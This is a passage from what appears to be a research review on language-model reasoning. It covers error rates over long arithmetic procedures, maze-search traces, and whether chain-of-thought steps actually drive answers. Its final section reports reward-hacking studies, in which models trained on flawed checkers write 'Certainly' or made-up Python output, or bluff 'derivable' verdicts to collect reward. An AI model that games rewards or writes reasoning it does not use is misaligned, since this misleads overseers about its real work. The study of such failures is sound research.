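| Own-value check | 47% | 59% |

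At equal tolerance, the direct comparison is about three points stricter. Loosening the tolerance adds about 13 points to either measure, which more than offsets that difference.

Arithmetic slips were the most common first error. State-tracking errors, in which a model uses the wrong operand, swaps the operands or skips a step, rose from 22.5% of first errors at 5 steps to 36.3% at 95. This suggests that models increasingly lose track of the procedure as it gets longer, but some of these errors may be misclassified arithmetic slips. A wrong value counts as a wrong-operand error if other available values would have produced it, and a longer procedure can have more available values, which makes a chance match more likely.

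Outputs with no readable answer made up 28.8% of the incorrect answers at 5 steps and 43.1% at 95 steps, or about 11% and 34% of all outputs. Among outputs with a readable answer, accuracy fell from about 71% to 31%. The prompt may have contributed to the missing answers, because it asks for every intermediate step but also says that the output must contain only the tagged answer. Some models lost credit this way even when their steps were correct. When Sarvam-30B got every step right, its first answer was correct only 45% of the time.

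### Separating length from number size

Longer procedures tend to produce larger numbers, so Panda and colleagues sorted the problems by the largest value in the correct computation. The table gives the accuracy of the 13 models for which they had complete outputs.

| Largest value | 5–15 steps | 85–95 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10² | 59.6% | 33.6% |
| 10² to 10⁴ | 54.7% | 37.3% |
| 10⁴ to 10⁷ | 40.1% | 15.4% |
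| 10⁷ to 10¹³ | 32.2% | 13.8% |
| 10¹³ to 10³¹ | 18.9% | 12.0% |

Accuracy decreases down each column as the numbers grow, with one exception, and across every row as the procedure gets longer. Excluding problems that contain infinite or undefined values changes accuracy by at most half a point, so these values explain very little of the difficulty.

The top row still doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the mix of problems also changes as procedures lengthen. With inputs from 1 to 10, five additions can never take the total above 60, but 95 additions almost always take it past 100. Easy addition problems therefore drop out of the row at longer lengths. This would lower accuracy by itself, since addition and subtraction together scored about 35 points higher than multiplication and division. The row also has no lower limit on size, so repeated division can produce tiny decimals.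 Missing answers count as wrong here too. Modular arithmetic with a single operation would be a cleaner control, because the operation and the range of values would be the same at every length.

Approximation also helps explain why models sometimes reach a correct answer after an incorrect step, which happened in 12% to 20% of examples for seven models. Ministral-3-14B (19.5%) and Magistral Small (18.4%) had the highest rates, and their step scores also rise most when the tolerance goes from 0.1% to 1%. Many of their "incorrect" steps are probably values that they rounded too coarsely to pass the step check but closely enough to get the final answer right.

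### Looking further back

Raising the look-back makes a model find operands among more of its earlier results. On procedures with mixed operations, the share of steps before the first error fell from 46.3% at look-back 1 to 37.2% at look-back 4, then stayed almost level up to look-back 7. Wrong-operand errors rose from 14.8% of first errors at look-back 1 to 22.5% at look-back 2, and never exceeded 25.5%. At look-back 1, every step combines the previous result with the second input, so a model barely has to search for operands. Choosing among several results seems to hurt performance more than reaching further back for one.

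Between look-back 1 and look-back 2, the ten models got fewer steps right before their first error, but their answer accuracy rose slightly, from 32.4% to 33.4%. A likely reason is that some results at look-back 2 no longer affect the answer, so a model can get them wrong and still answer correctly.

Accuracy for these models then fell to 22.1% at look-back 7, about 10 points below where it started. Panda and colleagues report a drop of 23.85 percentage points across all 15 models. The two figures are hard to reconcile because two of the other five models scored near zero throughout, so the remaining three would have had to lose about 85 points each. The 23.85 figure may be a relative decline.

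Number size may also confound look-back. At look-back 1, a multiplication always has the second input as one of its operands. At higher look-backs, it can multiply two earlier results, so the number of digits can grow much faster. The size table above sorts problems by length, not look-back, so it can't rule this out.

### Testing a constant error rate

The effect of length does not fit the simplest explanation, that every step carries the same small risk of error. Suppose each step is right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and any error makes the answer wrong. A procedure of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. An accuracy of 20% at 95 steps gives *p* = 0.20^(1/95), or about 0.983. At 5 steps, accuracy should then be 0.983⁵, or 92%, but the models averaged 63%.

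This pattern could mean that the first few steps are far riskier than the later ones, but an average over different models can produce it even if every model has a constant error rate per step. If a third of the attempts fail at any length, and each step in the other two thirds is right 98.7% of the time, accuracy is about 62% at 5 steps and 19% at 95, close to the observed 63% and 20%. The real mixture is more complicated, but it does include models that fail at any length, such as Mistral-7B and Olmo-3-7B, which averaged 1.5% and 2.0% over the whole benchmark.

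Missing answers also distort the calculation, but the simple model still doesn't fit when they are excluded. A constant success rate per step that gives 31% accuracy at 95 steps predicts 94% at 5 steps, whereas the actual figure among outputs with an answer is about 71%.

Step labels allow a better test because they don't depend on how a model presents its answer. If a model has the same probability *p* of getting each step right, the expected share of *n* steps it completes before its first error is (*p* + *p*² + … + *p*^*n*)/*n*. The table shows what this formula predicts at 95 steps, using the value of *p* that fits the result at 5 steps.

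| Measure | Observed at 5 steps | Predicted at 95 steps | Observed at 95 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63% | 0.02% | 20% |
| Steps before the first error (own values, 0.1% tolerance) | 88.8% | 25% | 28.4% |
| Steps before the first mismatch with the executor (1% tolerance) | 94.7% | 47% | 36.1% |

The own-value labels closely fit a constant error rate of about 4% per step. The comparison with the executor falls well below the constant-rate prediction, which suggests that mismatches become more frequent later in a procedure, though accumulated rounding could cause some of that. Neither result shows what happens within a single model. Mixing strong and weak models raises the average at 95 steps, while an error rate that climbs during each trace lowers it, so the second row could fit closely because these two effects cancel out.

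### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues measured each model's error rate at each point of a long task. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add that word's number to its running total. Because the prompt contains both the plan and the facts, a failure can't come from bad planning or missing knowledge, two disputed explanations for why models fail on long puzzles.

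A small gain in step accuracy can greatly increase the number of steps a model is likely to finish without a mistake. If step accuracy is a constant *p*, the model's success rate falls to *s* at a length of ln *s* / ln *p* steps. A model with 99% step accuracy would have an even chance of finishing 69 steps without a mistake, and one with 99.9% would have an even chance of finishing 693.

Over many turns, the models did much worse than their first-step accuracy would suggest. When answering without written reasoning, all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models except the smallest in each family got the first step right almost every time. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy per turn, measured with own-value labels, also declined as the task went on.

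Accuracy could fall over many turns because the context gets longer or because the model's earlier mistakes lead it to make more. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, accuracy was still lower than at the first turn, so context length has some effect, though it mostly disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Accuracy at turn 100 also fell as the proportion of errors in the history rose, even in larger models. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning.

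Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be partly because the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns and they did not refer back to their old answers. It is therefore still unclear whether mistakes lead to more mistakes within one long trace, which is the situation in Panda and colleagues' procedures.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could do no more than six. In September 2025, the longest lists that leading reasoning models could sum with at least 80% accuracy were 2,176 numbers for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its error rate were constant, GPT-5 would make about one uncorrected mistake per 10,000 steps. However, a sum can be split into parts and added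 in any order, so this task is less demanding than a procedure in which each step depends on the one before.

Linking problems into a chain can add difficulty beyond that of the individual problems. *R-Horizon* (2025) does this and reports that reasoning models score substantially below the accuracy predicted from their results on the separate problems.

### Irrelevant facts

Adding irrelevant facts makes a problem longer, so a fall in accuracy could come from the irrelevance or the added length. Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?*, separated the two with control problems. They started from 500 generated word problems and added a single irrelevant fact, or one or three groups of facts that support further irrelevant conclusions. Each control has as many facts as the problem it is paired with, but its solution needs all of them.

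| Model | Original problem | Three irrelevant groups added | Control with the same number of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 41.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.8% | 23.5% | 30.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 50.1% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 97.6% | 98.6% |

The control accounts for about half of Llama's 24-point drop, so irrelevance doesn't explain all of it. A solver has to do more work on the control than on the problem with irrelevant facts, yet three of the models did clearly better on the control. DeepSeek-R1 was so close to perfect that we can't learn much about it from this test. All of these models are from 2024 and early 2025.

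Opedal and colleagues also checked which conclusions the two smaller models derived before reaching a correct answer. The study's efficiency score is 100% if a model writes nothing beyond the shortest proof. Llama scored 60.2% when the irrelevant facts mentioned neither the person nor the object in the question. The score fell to 34.0% when they mentioned both, for example when the question asked about Bernhard's telescopes and the irrelevant facts mentioned telescopes belonging to Bernhard's student.

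Some of those extra lines may only have repeated facts from the problem. Counting only newly derived conclusions raised the scores but left a gap of 71.8% against 44.2%. The models therefore seem to use shared words to judge what is relevant. That is often sensible, but it leads them to derive true conclusions that the answer doesn't need.

### Proof depth and logical language

A deeper proof or a richer language can make a logic problem harder. Wang and colleagues vary the two separately in ScaleLogic, where they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B to choose among four candidate conclusions. The number of training steps needed for 90% accuracy grows as a power of proof depth, and the exponent rises with each addition to the language. The exponents for the simplest and richest languages are given earlier.

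| Language | Exponent | Effect of doubling the depth on training steps |
|---|---|---|
| If-then rules only | 1.05 | × 2.1 |
| Adding "and" | 1.67 | × 3.2 |
| Adding "not" | 1.77 | × 3.4 |
| Adding "or" | 2.11 | × 4.3 |
| Adding "for all" | 2.60 | × 6.1 |

Richer languages also make problems longer, but length doesn't explain the pattern. If-then problems of depth 96 have prompts of about 3,000 tokens, and the model needed 80 training steps to learn them. Problems in the full language at depth 8 have prompts of only 744 tokens but took 98 steps.

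To test whether the extra vocabulary was another cause, Wang and colleagues added empty phrases, such as "and True" and "or False", to the if-then rules. The exponent was 0.98 with these phrases and 1.06 without them over the same depths, so the words alone did not make deeper problems harder to learn. Adding either "not" or "or" raised the exponent whether or not the other was present, so the order in which they introduced the two didn't change the conclusion.

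Some properties still change together. The version with "for all" also lets one rule apply to several people in the same proof, so its higher exponent reflects both changes. When the researchers left out both "for all" and the reuse of rules, problems about two people were no harder to learn than problems about one. Depth also measures only the longest path through a proof. When a rule can have two conditions, a proof can branch, so two proofs of equal depth can contain very different numbers of inferences. The comparison by prompt length partly accounts for this.

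The fits cover depths only up to 96 for if-then rules and 14 for the full language, and most use a single training run per setting. The ordering held in a full repetition with Qwen3-8B and a partial one with Ministral3-3B. Because the training reward and the accuracy threshold both depend only on the chosen conclusion, the exponents can't show which steps become harder to learn.

Wang and colleagues also tested six larger models without special training, using the full language. GPT-4o's accuracy was close to chance by depth 8, and DeepSeek-V3.1's by depth 20. The reasoning models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-K2.5, lasted longer, but their accuracy fell markedly beyond depth 12. Qwen3.5-397B was still above chance at depth 32. Each depth had only 30 problems, so small differences between models could be due to chance. These results date from May 2026. None of the experiments on length,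 irrelevant facts or logical language included the leading models of December 2026: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

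## Comparing answers, written steps and internal computation

A step label shows whether a written step is correct, but not whether the model used that step to reach its answer. Models compute with internal activations (the numbers that pass between their layers) as well as text, so a model can write a sound derivation and get its answer some other way. To find out whether a step matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

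In the arithmetic instance from earlier sections, S3 is 10 and the correct next values are S4 = 7, S5 = 70 and S6 = 63. Suppose researchers change S4 to 9 and let the model continue from there. A model that uses the written value will compute 9 × 10 = 90 and then 90 − 9 = 81, while one that ignores it will give the same answer as before.

| Model writes S4, S5, S6 | Answer right? | Steps valid? | Answer after the change | Does the answer depend on S4? |
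|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 70, 63 | yes | yes | 81 | yes |
| 7, 70, 63 | yes | yes | 63 | no |
| 8, 80, 72 | no | no | 81 | yes |
| 8, 70, 63 | yes | no | 63 | no |

The first two rows contain the same text, so no checker can tell them apart. The third row shows that an invalid step can still determine the answer.

### Checking a maze search

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, compared right answers with valid traces on maze problems. A program can check every step of a search through a maze, although mazes are neither arithmetic nor logic. Each maze is a 30 × 30 grid of free cells and walls, and the model must give a path from a start cell to a goal cell.

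The traces come from A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. For each cell it reaches, A* records the length of the route so far and an estimate of the remaining distance, which here is the number of rows plus columns to the goal, ignoring walls. It keeps the cells it has reached but not yet explored on an open list. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest sum of length and estimate from this list, moves it to a closed list, and adds its free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it moves the goal to the closed list.

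Here is a complete trace for a tiny two-row grid with the start at (0,0), the goal at (2,0) and a wall at (1,0) that blocks the direct route. Each line gives the action, the cell's coordinates, the cost so far and the estimate.

```
create 0 0 c0 c2
close  0 0 c0 c2
create 0 1 c1 c3
close  0 1 c1 c3
create 1 1 c2 c2
close  1 1 c2 c2
create 2 1 c3 c1
close  2 1 c3 c1
create 2 0 c4 c0
close  2 0 c4 c0
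```

The checker replays these lines on its own open and closed lists and rejects the trace at the first error. There are seven kinds of error:

- a line that doesn't parse
- a wall cell
- a new cell that isn't next to the last closed one
- a return to a closed cell
- closing a cell that isn't on the open list
- never closing the goal
- a final path that differs from the one the search found

If a model left out `create 1 1 c2 c2`, the next line would be invalid because (1,1) would not be on the open list, but the model could still give the right path. The list of errors doesn't include closing a cell that doesn't have the lowest A* score, so the checker apparently accepts some searches that explore cells in a different order from A*.

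Valmeekam and colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes with their A* traces and paths. One model learned from loop-free mazes, which have a single route between any two cells, and another from mazes with randomly placed walls, which can contain loops. The researchers tested both models on five kinds of maze, with 1,000 mazes of each kind.

### Validity among right and wrong answers

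On new mazes of the kind it had trained on, the loop-free model gave the right answer 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those answers had valid traces. The random-wall model gave the right answer 56.2% of the time, and 81.1% of those answers had valid traces. To test the effect of length, the researchers trained another model on 50,000 loop-free mazes whose traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long.

| Length of the A* trace (tokens) | Right answers | Valid traces among right answers |
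|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 (training range) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

Length therefore accounts for a fall from 87.9% to 51.8%. The 97.7% comes from a different model with ten times as much training data. The last row is also imprecise because it is based on only 81 right answers. From sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 41% to 63%.

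Valmeekam and colleagues say their results show "a pronounced lack of correlation" between right answers and valid traces. But one bad operation makes a whole trace invalid, and the longest traces have about 850 operations if each operation takes five tokens. A model that gets 99.92% of operations right would write a valid trace of that length only about half the time.

Length doesn't explain the whole fall, though. If traces in the training range average 450 operations, the model made errors in about 0.03% of operations. At that rate, about 78% of the longest traces would be valid, so the model must also have made more errors per operation on the longest mazes.

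To measure a correlation, one also has to know how often wrong answers have valid traces. The paper's accuracy and error tables together give this comparison, with all five test sets pooled:

| Model | Valid traces among right answers | Valid traces among wrong answers | The same, counting mismatched paths as valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | 96% | 1.6% | up to 16% |
| Random-wall | 86% | 1.9% | up to 14% |

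The third column exaggerates the difference. A valid search always finds a real path, so if a model then gives a wrong path, its answer doesn't match its search. The checker counts that mismatch as an error, so a wrong answer can almost never pass. The last column corrects for this by treating every mismatch as a valid search followed by a wrong answer, and the difference is still large.

The random-wall model's results are more informative here. The loop-free model solved almost none of the mazes in two of the test sets, so its pooled figures partly reflect differences between kinds of maze. If all the loop-free model's valid searches with wrong paths came from the other three sets, they would make up as much as 55% of the wrong answers in those sets.

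In these models, the validity of a trace is a strong but imperfect sign that the answer is right. An invalid trace doesn't show that the model found the path without its search. If the bad operation is in a dead end, the part of the search that leads to the goal may be intact.

Puduppully and colleagues ran a similar comparison on iGSM, a word-problem benchmark built from arithmetic graphs. They trained a small model on correct traces for problems of up to 15 operations and tested it on longer ones. On problems with 23 operations, 68% of right answers (1,626 of 2,376) had valid traces, compared with 6% of wrong answers (109 of 1,720).

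They also recorded why the other 750 right answers had invalid traces. In 352 cases the trace didn't parse. In 234, a step used the wrong quantity or method but happened to get the right value, and in 119 a wrong value was later multiplied by zero. Such coincidences are common in iGSM's modular arithmetic, so most of these cases are weak evidence that the model computed the answer separately from its trace. Invalid steps can also be hard to spot, since 384 of the 750 traces pass every check that doesn't compare them with the problem.

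### Training on traces from other problems

Experiments with deliberately irrelevant traces provide a stronger argument against the importance of valid steps. Valmeekam and colleagues kept each maze and its correct path but replaced the A* trace with one from an unrelated maze. Models trained on these examples produced no valid traces. They learned to write a search through some other maze and then give a path through the maze they were given.

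| Training mazes | Test mazes | Accuracy with correct traces | Accuracy with swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | same kind | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Loop-free | loop-free with long corridors | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Loop-free | open caves | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random-wall | same kind | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random-wall | open caves | 62.1% | 95.4% |

A model trained on loop-free mazes without traces scored 10.0% on mazes of the same kind, so writing a trace helped greatly, even when the trace was unrelated to the problem. The advantage of swapped traces on random-wall mazes also held in a second training run, 86.8% to 64.9%.

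As the researchers swapped a larger proportion of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered. They suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. One possible reason is that a model trained on a mixture can't fully rely on its trace or fully ignore it.

The swapped models learned to solve mazes without a relevant trace. But the models trained on correct traces may have learned a different method, so we can't infer that they didn't use their traces. To test whether they used them, researchers would have to alter a search midway and see whether the path changed. The closest evidence in the paper is that in 8.2% of the loop-free model's responses, the search followed the rules but the model gave a different path from the one the search found.

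The replication on a pretrained model weakens the case further. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 loop-free mazes, this time with the A* traces written in structured English.

| Training data | Loop-free mazes | Long corridors | Open caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

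Training on swapped traces greatly improved the untuned model, which scored 1.3% on loop-free mazes, but training on answers alone improved it just as much. Correct traces added 21 percentage points on mazes with long corridors, and every right answer there had a valid trace. The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with their earlier ones, although swapped traces no longer had any clear benefit over answers alone. They note that Qwen may already have been able to solve mazes and needed only to learn the answer format.

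Irrelevant traces didn't help on arithmetic either. Puduppully and colleagues trained models on iGSM problems with traces altered in several ways. In the shuffled versions, they randomly reordered the tokens in the first part of each trace and left the rest intact.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
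| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

The swapped model did worse than the model with no trace, and on long problems it scored close to the 15% that always answering zero would get. Its high average in the first column comes from short problems. The model with no trace solved every problem of up to four operations, so it could solve those internally.

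This may also explain why shuffling 10% of the sentences did no harm. On a 15-operation problem, the shuffling removes only one or two readable steps, which the model can work out internally before writing the rest. Most of the content in these traces is still useful, even though the traces never pass the checker.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differ in how much work must be done in sequence. A longer iGSM problem adds operations, each of which depends on earlier results. An unfamiliar maze has a new layout but the same grid size, so a model may be able to process much of it at once.

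### Reinforcement learning and trace length

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained their models further with reinforcement learning, using GRPO, which samples several responses to each problem and reinforces the better ones. The random-wall model's accuracy on its own kind of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of right answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. As a share of all the mazes tested, right answers with valid traces fell from about 46% to 39%, while right answers with invalid traces rose from about 11% to 50%.

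| Stage | Right answer, valid trace | Right answer, invalid trace | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45.6% | 10.6% | 56.2% |
| Checkpoint 70 | 53.8% | 28.6% | 82.4% |
| Checkpoint 140 | 38.7% | 50.4% | 89.1% |

The number of mazes the model solved with valid traces rose until checkpoint 70 and fell only afterwards. Their share of correct answers fell even during the rise, because correct answers with invalid traces increased more. Across all five test sets, the error that increased most was trying to close a cell that wasn't on the open list, which rose from 18% to 40% of responses. Leaving out a `create` line can cause this error, so some of these traces may be abbreviated searches rather than wrong ones.

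Reinforcement learning doesn't always make traces less valid. After it, the loop-free model's accuracy on familiar mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and trace validity among right answers rose from 97.1% to 98.2%.

The researchers also tested whether models write longer traces for harder mazes. For the loop-free model, a long trace was a better sign that a maze was unfamiliar than that it was hard. The rank correlation between its trace lengths and those of A* was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on random-wall mazes. The model also solved only 5 of 100 trivial problems with no walls, and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

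### Changing a step to see whether the answer follows

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained very small models on arithmetic modulo 97 with one intermediate step. An example is 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, because −1 equals 96 modulo 97. To test a model, they replaced the first number in the written step with a random one. If 18 becomes 30, a model that uses the written step ("stepwise" reasoning) should answer 30 − 19 = 11, while a model that computes the answer from the original problem ("skip-step" reasoning) should still answer 96.

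The researchers varied the reliability of each source by corrupting some numbers in the training problems and some in the intermediate steps, while keeping the final answers correct. With no corruption, either method would give perfect answers, but the models learned stepwise reasoning, probably because getting the answer from the written step takes one operation and getting it from the original problem takes two. The models still used stepwise reasoning when the steps contained a little noise, but switched sharply to skip-step reasoning above a threshold. This threshold was higher when the researchers made the original problem harder.

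One model, trained on data with errors in 1% of problems and 10% of written steps, changed its method during training. It first learned to use the written step, which gave about 90% accuracy. It then became uncertain whenever the problem and the step disagreed, and finally learned to ignore the step, which raised accuracy to about 99%. This change was sensible because, when the two disagreed, the problem was right about eleven times as often as the step. Only the problem led to the right answer in about 9.9% of training examples, and only the step did in about 0.9%.

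A checker will accept a correct step and a correct answer even from a model that would have given the same answer after a wrong step. The timing of the change varied between training runs, and a larger model passed through the intermediate stage too quickly for the rise in uncertainty to show.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied nine existing open models and found that they used their written steps. A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After seeing three worked examples, the model wrote out the equations, calculated B = 5, substituted it to get A = 1 + 5, and answered 6.

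The researchers first used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a value from a model's activations. Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing its steps, the best probe identified B 50.5% of the time and A 17.9% of the time. While it was writing, both figures reached 100%. In six of the nine models, the accuracy for A before writing was 17.8% or 17.9%, which is probably the accuracy from always guessing the most common digit.

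A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model to combine six numbers into a target, with explicit backtracking. Probes on its activations predicted whether it would eventually succeed, and became very accurate by the end of the trace. But pushing the activations in the direction associated with success did not consistently improve the model's reasoning.

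Kudo and colleagues therefore also used activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one problem into a run on another. If the model then gives the first problem's answer, the copied activations must have carried the relevant information. Patching activations at the written steps could change the final answer in this way, while patching those at the original problem had little effect. The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended on the written result "B = 5" rather than the earlier "B = 2 + 3". The model seems to have reused its written result instead of recalculating it.

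Qwen2.5-7B solved 77.8% of the problems when it had to answer immediately, so the written results it relied on were often unnecessary. The problems required at most three calculations, and the researchers did not test whether something earlier had already determined the written steps.

### Patching activations and editing text

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared activation patching with the simpler method of editing the text. They used chains of two to six lookups, such as finding the *r* of *X* and then looking up another fact about the result. The words were made up so that a model couldn't answer from memory. For each step, they prepared a different result that would lead to a known final answer, and they counted the step as used only if the model switched to that answer.

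| Change made to Qwen3-4B's run | Model switches to the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Edit the text of the step | 88.2% |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch the activations at the step | 76.9% |
| Patch the same activations at a random position | 11.3% |

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how often models use their steps. They may be right, but their patch changes only one layer directly. Information about the original word can still reach later tokens from the layers below, so patching may miss some dependence. Text editing changes the word's representation in every layer, so the two methods also create different situations. In either case, most steps affected the answer.

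The smaller Qwen3-1.7B used its steps less, at 54.8% overall. Its rate fell from 68.4% on problems with two lookups to 29.7% on those with six, while Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% at every length. Two models from one family are too few to establish a general effect of size.

Models can also differ on the same logic problems. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step in a PrOntoQA proof, removed everything after it, and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct answer. The preference fell by 84% for Llama-3.1-8B and 21% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. It rose by about half for Gemma-2-9B, even though that model answered 99% of the original problems correctly.

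Llama's result is harder to interpret because the later steps were removed, and Llama may have needed those steps more than the corrupted one. Their removal can't explain Gemma's result, because Gemma was more confident without a complete proof. The questions have only two possible answers, so Gemma may have been able to answer them from the problem alone.

### Why the findings can coexist

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different properties. Valmeekam and colleagues ask whether a trace of several hundred operations is free of errors, while Kudo and colleagues ask whether an answer depends on a particular written value. A model could depend on nearly every line of a long search and still make one mistake that invalidates it, or it could write an error-free proof and not use it to reach its answer, as Gemma may have done.

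The studies also differed in how useful the written steps were for reaching the answer. In Kudo and colleagues' prompts, the worked examples were correct, so a written value was a reliable guide to the answer. In swapped-trace training, the written search was unrelated to the answer, so a model that relied on it would have failed. Wang and colleagues varied this reliability within a single task and produced both models that relied on the written steps and models that ignored them.

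Whether a model uses its written steps also depends partly on the problem's difficulty. A model has to write something useful once a problem needs more sequential work than it can do internally, as the iGSM results show. On easier problems, Gemma apparently ignored steps it didn't need, while Qwen2.5-7B used them anyway. A model that can answer without steps may therefore still use the ones it writes. To find out, researchers have to test that model on that task, and test it again after further training, because Wang and colleagues' model went from using its steps to ignoring them while its accuracy improved.

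## Training models under an exact checker

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers while making its traces less valid, as the maze experiments showed. The model learns to raise its reward, a number that a program assigns to each response. On ordinary tasks, the reward is often the only measure researchers have during training, so when it rises, they can't tell whether the model is improving or exploiting a flaw in the reward.

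Researchers can use a testbed to tell whether a model is solving problems or exploiting a flaw in its reward. They train the model on a deliberately flawed reward while an exact checker scores the same responses without affecting training. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed built on number puzzles, requires that the flawed reward be able to differ from the true one, and that the true reward be exact and take little compute.

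Most of the studies below use GRPO (the training method from the maze experiments) or a close variant. The model generates a group of responses to each problem, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the advantages are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If all four receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

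### Flawed rewards for sums

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added one kind of error at a time to an exact checker and tracked the true score on every response.

Moderate random errors in the checker only slowed learning. Rejecting correct answers that used a common formatting mark also only slowed it, because the models learned to avoid the mark. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted answers close to the right value, almost every response earned the reward by about step 50, and learning stalled. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models began mostly correct working with that word, and their true score levelled off lower than usual. When the word was "python", the models wrote Python-like code, made up its output, and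 ended with a true score near zero.

The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Errors that were lopsided around the right answer made one run collapse, while symmetric errors caused only a plateau, despite their higher rate.

### A reward that pays for an unproved claim

Bottman and Oblomkov study a hard-to-avoid flaw in rewards for checking code. Tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right, so a reward based on tests will give a high reward to a model that says "correct" about any program whose bug the tests miss.

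For Horn problems, a program can always compute whether a goal is derivable. The model must give its own verdict and support it with a certificate, either a proof or a closure.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| "Derivable", with a valid proof | 1 |
| "Derivable", without a valid proof | *b* |
| "Underivable", with a valid closure | *r* |
| "Underivable", without a valid closure | 0 |

If the goal is underivable, the verdict "derivable" is false but always earns *b*. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a bluff. The verdict "underivable" is an attempt, and it earns *r* only if the closure is valid, which happens with probability *p*. They set *b* above zero to imitate the code reward. When they rewarded only valid certificates, the model gave the true verdict on 90% to 99.5% of underivable problems throughout training.

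A short calculation predicts when bluffing will spread. Suppose a group of *n* responses to an underivable problem contains *k* bluffs and *n* − *k* attempts. The expected average reward is (*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*)/*n*. Subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of response gives:

- advantage of a bluff = ((*n* − *k*)/*n*) × (*b* − *pr*)
- advantage of an attempt = (*k*/*n*) × (*pr* − *b*)

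In a group that contains both bluffs and attempts, the two fractions are positive, so the signs of the advantages depend only on whether *pr* is larger than *b*. Honest verdicts should therefore persist if *pr*/*b* is above 1 and disappear if it is below 1. With *b* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.77, the break-even value of *r* is about 0.78. If *r* is 0.737, an attempt earns 0.57 on average. In a group of two bluffs and six attempts, each bluff then has an expected advantage of about 0.02 and each attempt about −0.01. These advantages are small, but they push the model in the same direction at every training step.

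### Why the threshold moves

The calculation leaves out the derivable problems, where "derivable" is the right answer. Training the model to answer "derivable" on those problems also makes it give that answer more often on underivable ones.

To include this effect, let *h* be the probability that the model answers "underivable" on a given problem. The problem's push on the verdict is proportional to *h*(1 − *h*) times the difference in expected reward between the two verdicts. The factor *h*(1 − *h*) is zero when the model always gives the same verdict, because the group then has nothing to compare. Let *W*ₜ be the sum of these factors over the underivable problems and *W*ₒ the sum over the derivable ones. Let *c* be the amount by which the right verdict outearns the wrong one on derivable problems. Finally, let *s* measure how strongly an update on a derivable problem moves the verdict on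 an underivable one, compared with an update on another underivable problem. Honest verdicts then become more common when

*W*ₜ(*pr* − *b*) > *s* *W*ₒ *c*, or equivalently *pr*/*b* > 1 + κ, where κ = *s* *W*ₒ *c* / (*W*ₜ *b*).

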